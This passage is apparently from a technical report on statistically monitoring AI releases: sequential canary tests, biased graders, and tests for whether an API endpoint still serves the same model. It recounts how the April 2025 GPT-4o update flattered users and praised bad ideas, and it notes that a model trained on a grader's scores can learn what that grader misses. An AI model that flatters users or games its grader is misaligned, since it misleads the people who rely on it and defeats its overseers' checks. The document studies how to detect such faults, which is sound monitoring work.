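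Lindon and colleagues report two canaries of Netflix's viewing software. In one, the new version increased PlayDelay. The *p-value*, which measures how surprising the data would be if the new version were no slower, fell below 0.01 after about 65 seconds. After 100 seconds, the 99% confidence band put the increase between 11 and 255 milliseconds at the median and between 51 and 635 milliseconds at the 75th percentile. Netflix stopped the release before it reached all users.

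In the other case, a bug prevented some devices from playing videos. A video that never starts has no PlayDelay, so Netflix also records every successful start. The new version produced fewer successful starts, and the test detected this after 11.08 seconds. Lindon and colleagues say that Netflix's existing fixed-sample approach would have taken 30 minutes or more in both cases.

Netflix selected these two successes and kept the traffic figures confidential. The comparison with 30 minutes is also imperfect. A fixed-sample test has a narrower band, so one planned for the 65th second would probably have found the slower starts too, although nobody could have known beforehand to choose that moment. Detecting a problem this quickly depends on heavy traffic and on measurements that arrive almost immediately. An AI operator can measure delays and error messages that fast, but judging whether an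 answer is correct usually takes longer.

### Counting errors and failed answers

The operator can compare counts of errors, refusals or failed answers. Lindon and colleagues test the times between events, which assumes the typical gap stays the same throughout the canary. This is reasonable for a test that lasts seconds, but less so for rare events, which need a longer test, because usage changes over the day.

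Lindon and Malek, in *Anytime-Valid Inference For Multinomial Count Data*, ignore when each event happened and record only which version produced it. If the versions are equally good and get equal traffic, the next error is equally likely to come from either one, whether the hour is busy or quiet. The operator can therefore treat the errors as coin tosses and test whether the coin is fair.

Their test works like a bet against a fair coin. A gambler starts with a stake of 1 and divides it between the two versions before each error, putting more on the version that has produced more errors so far. After a errors from the canary and b from the baseline, the gambler has

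2^(a+b) × a! × b! / (a + b + 1)!

If the coin is fair, the chance that this amount ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. An alarm set at 20 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, even if the operator checks after every error. If all the errors come from the canary, the seventh brings the amount to 16 and the eighth to 28, which triggers the alarm. The amount is a kind of e-value, a measure of evidence that is also useful for monitoring live endpoints.

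Suppose the old version fails 2% of requests and the new one 3%. The canary then produces 60% of the failures, and if they split exactly as expected, the alarm comes after about 280 failures, or about 5,600 requests per version. Detecting a one-point gap with continuous bands takes 330,000. A single planned test with 80% power needs about 3,800, so continuous monitoring requires relatively few extra requests here.

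In another Netflix canary, this method took less than a second to find a fault that would have affected about 60% of devices. The method also works when the operator sees only successes, such as completed sign-ups in a Netflix test of payment options. Lindon and Malek say it could have identified the better option in about one week instead of nine. An AI operator could similarly count the code edits that users accept, without having to decide when a user has given up.

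The same test can check whether the random assignment works. In one example, an experiment should have split its users 10%, 40% and 50% among three groups, but a bug changed the shares to 10%, 30% and 60%. The test detected the mismatch after 144 users. An operator could use it to compare the number of requests reaching each pool of servers with the intended number. This might reveal misrouting like that of August 2025 without grading any answers.

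### Answers graded by another model

A language model usually gives no error message when its answer is wrong, so a person or a program has to grade the answers. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) proposes sending perhaps 10% of live traffic to the canary and scoring both versions automatically. This can reveal faults on real documents that a prepared test set missed, but the result depends on the grader as well as the model.

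If a grader recognises 80% of bad answers and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones, true failure rates of 2% and 3% appear as 6.5% and 7.25%. The gap shrinks from 1 percentage point to 0.75, and the wrongly rejected answers add noise. A single planned test with 80% power then needs about 17,900 requests per version instead of 3,800.

More data can compensate for these errors if the grader's error rates are the same for both versions. They may differ, for instance, if the grader is biased toward the new version's style. If it wrongly rejects 5% of the old version's good answers but only 4% of the new version's, the measured failure rates become 6.5% and 6.3%. The new version then looks slightly better although it is worse, and a larger sample only makes the wrong conclusion seem more certain. The operator can check for this bias by having people regrade a random sample of answers from both versions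 without knowing which version wrote them.

### Requests from the same user or server

The tests for counts and distributions also assume that observations are independent. If one user's software retries a failing request eight times, the eight errors could trigger the alarm by themselves, although they may all have one cause. The design effect described earlier roughly measures the loss of precision. With 50 requests per user and a correlation of 0.05 between requests from the same user, 10,000 requests give about as much precision as 2,900 independent ones.

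An operator could reduce this clustering by assigning each request separately, but the two versions would then affect each other within a conversation. Google warns that a canary's response can change the client's next request, which may go to the control. With a language model, a bad answer from the canary would stay in the session history that the old version reads next. Assigning each user to one version avoids most of this interference but reduces the effective sample size.

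Ham and colleagues developed confidence sequences for repeated observations of the same user. Their method treats each user's possible outcomes as fixed, so the only randomness comes from how treatments are assigned. The outcomes can therefore depend on one another in any way, and an earlier treatment can affect a later result.

Requests are also clustered by server. Google notes that a difference between canary and control may reflect the machines as much as the change. If 10,000 requests go to three instances, even a correlation of 0.001 between requests to the same instance means they provide only as much information as about 2,300 independent requests. A slow machine in the canary group could make a harmless release look bad, while one in the baseline group could hide a real fault. A null test, which runs the old version on both groups before the canary begins, would show how much the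 groups differ.

### Stopping harmful rollouts early

In one application of their method, Ham and colleagues found that Netflix could have stopped a harmful experiment on 30,000 people after the first 100. But some faults take longer to appear. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) considers memory leaks, in which a program keeps taking memory until the device runs out and the program crashes. Until the crash, both versions may look equally good.

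Several earlier sequential tests assume that the ratio between the two versions' error rates stays constant, which a memory leak violates. The 2026 method does not make this assumption, and it allows for users who join at different times. It estimates what would have happened if every device had received the new version. The paper applies the method to a real canary that randomly assigned half the devices to each version. A delayed fault in an AI system, such as the Claude Code bug that appeared only after an idle hour, presents the same difficulty, and no test can detect it until some canary sessions have lasted long enough to trigger it.

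Spotify receives most of its data once a day and uses *group sequential tests*, which divide the permitted false-alarm rate among a limited number of looks at the data. In its simulations with 500 users per group and 14 looks, these tests detected a moderate difference about 90% of the time when the planned sample size was correct, compared with about 70% for tests designed for continuous monitoring. But the group sequential tests' false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 7% or 8% when the experiment collected more data than planned. Continuous monitoring suits error messages that arrive every second, but an operator whose graders deliver scores in daily batches would probably do better with a group sequential test.

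*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) shows how the protection against repeated looks can disappear. It simulated experiments judged by AI analysts whose methods kept changing. In one case, the analyst's developer turned on sequential testing, then removed it after a performance report showed far fewer launches. Analysts that checked the data daily without sequential testing exceeded the 5% error limit. The developer also wrote a rule that required a p-value below 0.0004 on days 4 to 13, or below 0.0414 on day 14. For a single metric, the daily thresholds add up to 4.54% over the 11 days, so the rule stays within 5% however closely the daily results are related.

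Many canary comparisons find no significant difference in either direction. *Neutral Is Not Free* (2026) proposes blocking a release in this case if its expected harm exceeds a limit that the company sets in advance. This rule blocks harmless releases more often when the experiment is noisier, which gives teams a reason to collect enough data. Under Kayenta's rule, by contrast, noisy data makes approval more likely.

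## Why a canary can pass a bad release

In April 2025, OpenAI tried an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on a small group of users. They liked it, so OpenAI released it to everyone, but had to withdraw it within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily, behaviour that AI researchers call *sycophancy*. The trial had missed the problem because it measured what users liked, and no other test had measured sycophancy.

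### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI updates ChatGPT's model by training it further. The model writes answers, several *reward signals* score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

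OpenAI's engineers produced many candidate versions and put the few that scored best on intelligence and safety into an A/B test, in which different users get different versions. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that the standout was a version known internally as HH. Four employees told them that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use prepared prompts instead of live traffic, also generally looked good.

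In the remaining check, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check", experienced staff talk to the model. OpenAI says that some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy and some were more worried about tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease.

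The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained at once. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The rollback replaced HH with GG, a version from late March that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic. OpenAI didn't go back further because that would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. If OpenAI compared HH with GG, a sycophancy test that measured only the difference between them would have understated how sycophantic HH was.

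### Approval as a measure of quality

A sound experiment can favour the worse model. In a hypothetical example, users approve of 70% of ordinary answers and 80% of flattering ones. The old version flatters in 5% of its answers and the new one in 25%, so approval rises from 70.5% to 72.5%. By the formula for comparing two samples, an operator would need about 8,000 ratings per version to detect this rise, and would then correctly conclude that users prefer the new version. Grading about 50 answers from each version for flattery would be enough to reveal the problem.

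The experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) suggest that real users respond this way. Sycophantic answers increased people's trust in a model and their intention to use it again. The effects held across scenarios, and none of the personal traits studied significantly changed their size, so a more representative test group would probably have liked HH too.

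The newsletter Interconnects suggests that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. Someone who has just proposed a business has a stake in hearing that it is good, while a stranger reading the exchange does not. An operator could ask strangers to grade a sample of answers, but would still have to tell them to look for flattery. Return rates are a poor substitute for this grading, because users can come back to a flattering assistant as well as a useful one.

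### What OpenAI did afterwards

OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It said it would add sycophancy tests, improve its A/B tests and give more weight to testers' judgement. It also planned to offer some updates to volunteers first in an "alpha" phase, and to explain known limitations when it announced small updates.

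Within months of missing sycophancy in April, OpenAI had a test for it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a sycophancy score of 0.052 for the main non-reasoning GPT-5 model and 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, where lower is better. In early A/B tests on live traffic, sycophancy in a random sample of answers was 69% lower for free users and 75% lower for paying users. OpenAI had also used sycophancy scores as a reward in training. If the same grader produced the training and test scores, which the card's sycophancy section doesn't specify, some of the improvement could come from the model learning what that grader overlooks.

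In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance on the chatbot, and mental health emergencies other than suicide, to its standard tests for future releases (*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the model did somewhat worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about emotional reliance, but the difference was not statistically significant. Live experiments showed no increase in undesirable answers. OpenAI said it would keep monitoring and investigate the disparities between the simulated and live tests.

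OpenAI's commercial measures changed less. Its *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company changed how it uses feedback and is working on measures of long-term usefulness. OpenAI still counts whether users return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an internal memo in October 2025 set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. People at OpenAI who choose between versions therefore still have a reason to favour the one that brings users back.

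### Who takes part in the trial

Even with the right measure, a canary can miss a fault that harms only some users. Google notes that a canary needs more traffic when requests are varied than when they are uniform, and few services receive requests as varied as a chatbot's.

OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A canary with 10,000 users would include about seven such users. To detect a rise in the rate of bad responses to them from 10% to 20%, an operator would need about 200 relevant conversations per version. If each of these users had one such conversation a week, each version would need about 280,000 users for a week.

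The operator also has to find those conversations. If one message in 10,000 is relevant, a detector that catches every relevant message but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will produce about ten false flags for each true one. OpenAI therefore supplements live measurements with offline tests of more than a thousand difficult conversations in each area. These tests give far more evidence about a rare group, but only if someone thought of the group beforehand.

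Volunteers in an alpha phase can describe problems that a thumbs-up button cannot record, but they are likely to be unusually interested in the technology. Staff trials have a similar weakness, and many Anthropic employees were not using the public build of Claude Code.

### Effects that take time

How long a canary can last depends partly on how often the company releases software. Google points out that a team releasing daily cannot run week-long canaries one at a time, and a team releasing 20 times a day has to make them much shorter. For systems that process long jobs, such as video encoding, Google advises running the canary for at least as long as one job takes. By the same reasoning, a canary for an AI agent that works on a project for three days should last at least three days.

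A relationship with a chatbot has no natural end. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation of the April failure, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. A compliment may please someone on the first day and irritate them by the twentieth, or it may gradually make them dependent. ChatGPT's memory can also change how the model treats a user. OpenAI found that memory sometimes worsened sycophancy, although it had no evidence of a broad effect.

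Research by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, including a month-long study of 981 people, found that extended daily use was associated with worse outcomes for users. This does not show that heavy use caused the harm, since unhappy people may use chatbots more. But if harm takes weeks of use to build up, a shorter canary will miss it, however many people take part.

Google recommends several stages for measures that are slow or noisy. In the first stage, which is small, the operator checks for crashes and failed requests. Later stages include more users and subtler measures. For a chatbot, the operator could grade answers for flattery in the second stage and survey regular users in the third. Keeping a random group on the old version after the rollout would extend the comparison to months, but the operator would have to run two versions.

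### Faults that appear only at full load

A canary can also be too small to strain the system. Google advises giving it load in proportion to its share of the service. If 5% of traffic goes to 10% of the servers, each canary server does about half as much work as each of the others. The canary servers may then process smaller batches, which could hide a fault like the one in Anthropic's token selection.

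Even when each canary server carries the same load as the other servers, the canary may be too small to strain a system that they all share. For example, a search tool is running at 70% of its capacity when a new model version is released that makes twice as many searches per request. With the new version on 5% of traffic, the tool runs at 73.5% of capacity and nobody notices a problem. The tool reaches its limit when the new version has about 43% of traffic, and a full release would need 140% of its capacity. An overloaded tool slows down for both versions, so comparing them may show no difference. The operator has to measure the tool's total load and estimate what it would be after a full release.

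A change after the canary has ended can also make a fault grow, as the load-balancing change of August 2025 did with Anthropic's misrouting.

An operator can test a new version under realistic load without exposing users by copying live requests to it and discarding its answers, which Google calls traffic teeing. Google warns that the copies can distort the results, for instance when both versions share a cache and one finds data that the other has just stored. Conversations are also a problem, because each copied request contains the old version's earlier replies and the user never reacts to the new version's answer. Teeing could show that a single reply is flattering, but not how a month of such replies affects someone.

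### Changes released together

Google recommends small releases of self-contained changes and strongly advises against running several canaries at once, because their effects can mix. By contrast, OpenAI's update deliberately combined many small training changes, which the company tests separately first.

Separate tests can miss a combined effect even when each test is accurate. In a simplified case, the main reward signal prevents sycophancy as long as it carries at least 60% of the total weight. Three changes each take 15 points from an initial 100%. Any one of them leaves 85% and any two leave 70%, but all three leave 55%, so even testing every pair would miss the fault. Ten changes have 1,023 possible combinations, too many to train and test a model for each.

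OpenAI A/B tested the combined version on users, so the test could have exposed the interaction if it had measured sycophancy. Combining the changes also made the cause harder to identify. OpenAI wrote that each change may have contributed, while Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams blamed the model's training for giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Google's advice is hard to follow here because removing one change from a trained model generally requires retraining it.

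Even when changes are released one at a time, small regressions can add up if each version is compared only with the last. An operator who accepts up to two points more sycophancy per update could add ten points in five updates without failing a canary. Altman's remark that the "last couple of" updates were too sycophantic suggests that HH continued an existing trend. A fixed upper limit on sycophancy would stop such a trend, whichever version served as the baseline.

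### Limiting harm without detecting the fault

One defence of canaries is that they are useful even when their measurements fail, because they limit how many people receive a bad release. In Google's simple model, the damage from a bad release is proportional to the traffic exposed to it. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so a release to 1% of them would have reached about five million. If OpenAI had taken as long to notice the fault as it would have after a full release, a hundredth as many people would have received the bad version.

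This protection lasts only while the operator keeps the release small. OpenAI's A/B test limited the harm until the company, encouraged by good results, expanded the release from a small group to everyone in two days. A longer stop at 1% would have kept most users safe while the complaints came in, so there is reason to expand slowly even when every measure looks good.

Complaints can also reveal faults that the chosen metrics miss. If one user in 100,000 complains publicly about a fault, a test with 50,000 users has about a 61% chance of producing no complaints, while a release to five million would produce about 50. By the time OpenAI published its first explanation of GPT-4o's sycophancy, several journalists had contacted Willison about it, as he mentions in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

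People who complain are not a random sample, but a staged rollout lets staff compare complaints about the new and old versions. If 1% of users have the new version and they send ten of the next 100 complaints, this is very unlikely to be chance, provided that people complain independently. A widely shared example can prompt others to look for the same fault, so that their complaints are no longer independent. But staff can check an example such as the cereal cafe themselves, and a model that praises an obviously bad idea has a problem even if the person who reported it was not typical.

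A canary gives less protection when harm develops slowly. If an operator expands a release to 1%, 10%, 50% and 100% of users in successive weeks, a harm that takes four weeks to develop first appears a week after everyone has received the new version. Google notes that the proportional model does not cover incidents such as data leaks, where even a small canary could do damage that a rollback cannot undo.

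According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI has since added alignment tests that can block internal use of the model, followed by a period of restricted deployment before staff could use it widely as a coding agent. OpenAI introduced these measures because of the model's hacking ability and the attack on Hugging Face, so they do not show whether the company now blocks releases over personality.

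Complaints are least reliable when users like the harmful behaviour. Hill and Valentino-DeVries counted almost 50 people who had a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT, of whom three died and nine ended up in hospital. These cases do not show that any particular update caused the harm, but some of the users ChatGPT misled had trusted it. OpenAI later replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which outside experts judged safer. An operator counting complaints would have kept GPT-4o, because some users complained that GPT-5 was colder and that they had lost a friend.

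What users write can still reveal a problem if someone looks for more than approval. In March 2025, a month before HH, Altman and other leaders received emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining mysteries of the universe to them. These users would have counted as delighted in a satisfaction score. Altman asked colleagues to investigate, but OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

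## Testing whether a live endpoint still serves the same model

An operator can run a canary comparison only while the old and new versions are both live. After the rollout, the operator has only records of the old version, and a customer who rents a model through an API has only the answers the endpoint returns. Either can still test whether the endpoint behaves as it did last month.

### Model Equality Testing

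*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) frames this question as a two-sample test, a form that later work has adopted. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from the endpoint and from a reference, then runs the test on the two sets of answers. The reference may be a trusted copy of the model or the same endpoint at an earlier date.

Whole answers are too varied to count, because even a healthy copy rarely writes the same 50 tokens twice. Gao and colleagues therefore choose a *kernel*, which in statistics is a function k that measures how similar two answers are. From it they calculate the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), a distance between the two distributions. Its square is

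MMD² = (average k between two reference answers) + (average k between two endpoint answers) − 2 × (average k between a reference answer and an endpoint answer).

If the sources are alike, answers from different sources resemble each other as much as answers from the same source, and the result is close to zero. (Gao and colleagues use the name MMD for the squared quantity.)

Their preferred kernel counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. If each word is one token, "the cat sat" and "the dog sat" score 2. With this kernel, the formula reduces to a comparison of token frequencies. Let P_i(v) be the share of reference answers with token v in position i, and let Q_i(v) be the same share for the endpoint. Then

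MMD² = the sum over all i and v of [P_i(v) − Q_i(v)]².

For example, if a reference model answers a question with "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time, and the endpoint gives each answer 50% of the time, MMD² is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

This kernel ignores how tokens combine. Suppose one version answers "yes, because" half the time and "no, although" the other half, while another splits its answers evenly between "yes, although" and "no, because". Each token is as common at each position in one version as in the other, so the MMD is zero. Kernels that compare whole answers can in theory detect any difference, but they generally needed far more samples in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

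The experiments began with known changes to five open models. Some versions were quantized, with weights stored in fewer bits, and others had a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in their wording. Each test used 25 prompts from Wikipedia and an average of ten answers per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the median power was 77.4%, but individual results varied widely. The test detected the 8-bit version of Llama-3 70B every time but the 8-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B only 8% of the time, barely above the false-alarm rate.

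In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at which nine companies sold access to four of Meta's Llama models. They considered both 32-bit and 16-bit weights acceptable, and flagged the 11 endpoints that differed from both. These included all four of Perplexity's endpoints. On the Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed optimisations that could alter the answers. These results are two years old, so they are weak evidence about the same companies today.

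### Log-probability tracking

Each of those audits cost less than a dollar, but repeating them every hour on hundreds of endpoints would be expensive. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) reduced the cost by getting more information from each token. Some APIs return a *log probability* for each of the most likely tokens, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. For example, a log probability of −0.5 corresponds to a probability of 61%.

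The tester sends the single letter "x" as a prompt and requests one token of output, along with the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely candidates. Batching and hardware make these values vary slightly between requests, so the tester sends the request N times before and N times after a possible change.

The next step is to list every token that appears in any of the responses. If a token is missing from one response, the tester assigns it the lowest log probability in that response, since its true value cannot be higher. The tester then averages each token's log probability within each sample. The test statistic S is the average, over all listed tokens, of the absolute difference between the two samples' averages:

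S = (1/n) × the sum over all n tokens of |average before − average after|.

Suppose there are two tokens, and the average goes from −0.50 to −0.56 for one and from −1.20 to −1.10 for the other. The absolute differences are 0.06 and 0.10, so S is 0.08.

A *permutation test* then shows whether S is larger than chance would explain. The tester pools all 2N responses, splits them at random into two groups of N, recalculates S, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of splits with an S at least as large as the original S. Ten responses before and ten after can be split in 184,756 ways, so even small samples can produce a very low p-value.

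Log probabilities help because each response gives the token's probability directly, with only numerical noise added. In the example, the first token's probability fell from about 61% to 57%. A tester who saw only the chosen tokens would need about 3,000 answers per sample to detect that fall with 80% power, by the formula for comparing two pass rates.

### The TinyChange benchmark

Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a set of 290 altered versions of five open models, to measure how small a change such tests can detect. Some versions received 1 to 512 steps of extra training, while others had a fraction of their weights removed or random noise added to the weights. They compared log-probability tracking with Model Equality Testing and with a set of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions.

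| Method | Score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The score is the probability that an altered model produces a larger test statistic than an unaltered one, averaged over the benchmark. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The costs are for hourly sampling at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

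The 95% confidence intervals of the first two scores overlap (0.864 to 0.958 for log-probability tracking and 0.802 to 0.944 for the algebra questions). The study's evidence that tracking is cheaper is therefore much stronger than its evidence that tracking is more accurate overall. Tracking has a clearer advantage in detecting very small changes. When Chauvin and colleagues deleted some of a model's weights, tracking reliably detected the loss of one weight in 1,024. The algebra questions detected the loss reliably only when it reached one weight in 16, and Model Equality Testing only when it reached half the weights.

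### Suspected changes on live endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months, comparing each set of 24 hourly responses with the previous 24. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per test, hourly testing would give about 88 false alarms per endpoint each year, so they flagged a change only when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

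This rule found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Without an independent record of what the providers had changed, nobody can say how many of the 37 were real or how many changes the rule missed. Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, although Nebius said it made changes regularly.

The method also depends on the provider's cooperation. On OpenRouter, a gateway to models from more than 60 providers, only 23% of reachable endpoints returned log probabilities on request. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token requests there.

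### Word counts and other features of the text

A tester without log probabilities has to work from the text. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) reduced each answer to a few simple measures, such as its word count, its share of long words and the positivity of its language. They compared each measure between two samples with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest difference between the samples in the share of answers at or below any one value.

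Five OpenAI models each wrote 22,000 fictional reviews, news stories and tweets. Word count distinguished the models about as well as more elaborate measures did. But these comparisons used samples of 8,800 to 22,000 texts, far more than the 250 answers in a typical run of Model Equality Testing.

Dima and colleagues also added a line to a Llama model's system prompt that described the model as either the saddest or the happiest ever. The test detected both additions in samples of 3,000 book reviews, even though single reviews still looked ordinary. Both lines lowered the average positivity score, from 0.58 to 0.42 for the sad version and to 0.48 for the happy one, so the direction of the change would have misled anyone trying to guess its cause.

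### Border inputs

Another approach is to look for prompts where a tiny change in the model alters the answer. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) calls these *border inputs*. At a border input, two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most probable next token.

Suppose two tokens are far ahead of all others, and the first one's raw score exceeds the second's by g. At temperature T, the model picks the first token with probability

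1 / (1 + e^(−g/T)).

If an update raises g from 0 to 0.01, this probability rises from 50% to 50.25% at a temperature of 1, a change that is nearly impossible to detect. At a temperature of 0.01 it rises to 73%, and it approaches 100% as the temperature falls towards zero. If g was already 1, the model picks the first token almost every time at low temperature, both before and after the update. Chauvin and colleagues prove more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, small changes become easier to detect where there is a tie and harder to detect where there is none.

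Exact ties should almost never occur in theory, but rounding and batching produce them. To find border inputs, the tester sends many random short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that give more than one answer. The tester then records 50 answers to each of five border inputs as a baseline and later sends each prompt three more times. Three answers to a single prompt would be weak evidence, because a prompt with two equally likely tokens gives the same answer three times in a row 25% of the time. The chance that all five prompts would each repeat a single answer is only about 0.1%.

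On a nine-model version of TinyChange, this method scored 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year, using only text. The closest text-only alternative, Model Equality Testing at temperature zero, scored 0.88 and cost $67 a year. The researchers found border inputs on up to 78% of 131 inexpensive endpoints.

They also monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. This time one change could be confirmed independently, because Together AI's public changelog recorded that the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one. A change counted only if the endpoint had been stable for at least four days and then differed for at least as long, so they would not have counted a fault that lasted a day or two.

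### Behavioural fingerprints and e-values

Border inputs differ from model to model, and a tester may have to find new ones after every change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system that avoids this problem by sending the same fixed prompts to every endpoint. It makes 800 short requests and converts each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the answer's content. Together, the embeddings form the endpoint's fingerprint.

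The system compares two fingerprints by their *energy distance*, which for each prompt is

A test for whether the endpoint still serves the same model can compare its old and new answers by computing 2 × (average distance between an old and a new answer) − (average distance between two old answers) − (average distance between two new answers).

This is closely related to MMD², but uses distances instead of similarities. The system sums the results across all prompts and computes a p-value with a permutation test.

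Stability Monitor takes a new fingerprint every few hours, so it has the same problem of repeated looks as a canary. It therefore gathers its evidence as *e-values*, which are nonnegative scores that average at most 1 if nothing has changed. One valid way to turn a p-value p into an e-value is 1/(2√p), which converts 0.01 into 5, 0.04 into 2.5 and 1 into 0.5.

The tester can multiply the scores if each new one would still average at most 1 whatever the earlier scores were. An alarm set at a product of 20 then has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, as in the betting test for canary errors. A single p-value of 0.04 is weak evidence when a system runs many tests, but the scores from four in a row multiply to 39 and trigger the alarm.

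Comparing every fingerprint with the same baseline makes this guarantee harder to achieve. If the baseline was unusual by chance, every later fingerprint will look different from it, so the later scores are not independent evidence. Leshin and colleagues do not explain how their system accounts for this, though it remained stable between changes in their controlled tests.

In those tests they changed a model's family, version, serving software, quantization or temperature. All but one of the changes triggered an alarm at the next hourly fingerprint. The exception, a small reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, took 18 fingerprints to detect.

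### Mixtures of healthy and altered servers

All these tests treat an endpoint as a single source of answers, although it may have thousands of servers behind it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) notes that a provider under heavy load may send some requests to a less busy variant of the model. Users then receive a mixture of answers from normal and altered servers, as they also do when requests are misrouted or a pool of servers is faulty.

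Let P be the distribution of answers from healthy servers and R the distribution from altered ones. If a share p of requests reaches the altered servers, the endpoint's distribution is

Q = (1 − p)P + pR.

Token frequencies mix in the same proportions. For every token v and position i,

Q_i(v) − P_i(v) = p × [R_i(v) − P_i(v)].

Each difference is therefore p times as large as if all servers had changed. The MMD is a distance, so it is also multiplied by p, and MMD² is multiplied by p². The same holds for any other kernel, because the MMD is always the distance between average features of the answers, and these averages mix in the same way.

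In the earlier example, healthy servers answer "yes" 60% of the time and altered ones 50%. If 0.8% of requests reach altered servers, the endpoint's share of "yes" answers falls only to 59.92%. This dilution reduces MMD² from 0.02 to 0.00000128, a factor of 15,625.

The random error in the measured MMD² is inversely proportional to the number of answers. The tester therefore needs 1/p² times as many answers to keep the same power. The next table starts from 250 answers per source, the number at which Gao and colleagues measured a median power of 77.4%.

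| Share of requests reaching altered servers | MMD² compared with a full change | Answers needed from each source |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 250 |
| 50% | 1/4 | 1,000 |
| 16% | 1/39 | 9,800 |
| 10% | 1/100 | 25,000 |
| 0.8% | 1/15,625 | 3.9 million |

The fleet's average pass rate followed the same inverse-square rule. The table assumes that the load balancer picks a server independently for each probe. If routing is sticky and all 250 probes reach one server, the tester sees either the full change or none of it. When 0.8% of the fleet has changed, the tester sees no change about 99% of the time.

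Average log probabilities also move by only p times the full change. Tracking starts from a much smaller number of requests, but it can't detect altered servers it never reaches. If 0.8% of requests go to altered servers, there is an 82% chance that 24 hourly requests will all miss them.

When a tester compares an endpoint with its own earlier output, only a change in the share of requests that reach altered servers affects the result. If that share was 5% when the tester recorded the baseline and is still 5%, the two samples match and the test passes.

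### An experiment with mixed texts

Dima and colleagues blended texts from two OpenAI models to make pairs of collections in which the share from one model differed by a fixed amount. With 22,000 texts per collection, comparing word counts detected a difference of two percentage points in 84% of pairs and a one-point difference in none. With 11,000 texts, it detected a three-point difference in 97% of pairs and a two-point difference in none.

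These results fit the mixture formula. The largest gap between two curves also shrinks in proportion to the difference in shares. With 22,000 texts per sample, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can detect a gap of about 1.3 percentage points or more. A two-point difference in shares produces that gap only if the two models' own word-count curves are about 65 points apart somewhere. That is plausible here, because one model wrote more than 2.5 times as many tokens per text as the other. Models that write answers of similar length would be much harder to tell apart in a mixture.

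The experiment probably made detection look more predictable than it would be in practice. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate should flag a few pairs by chance, but this one flagged none of the pairs that differed by one point. This is probably because the collections in each pair shared most of their texts, which removed much of the random variation.

### What a positive result leaves open

An alarm doesn't show how a change is spread across the fleet, because the MMD can be the same whether every server changed slightly or a few changed a lot.

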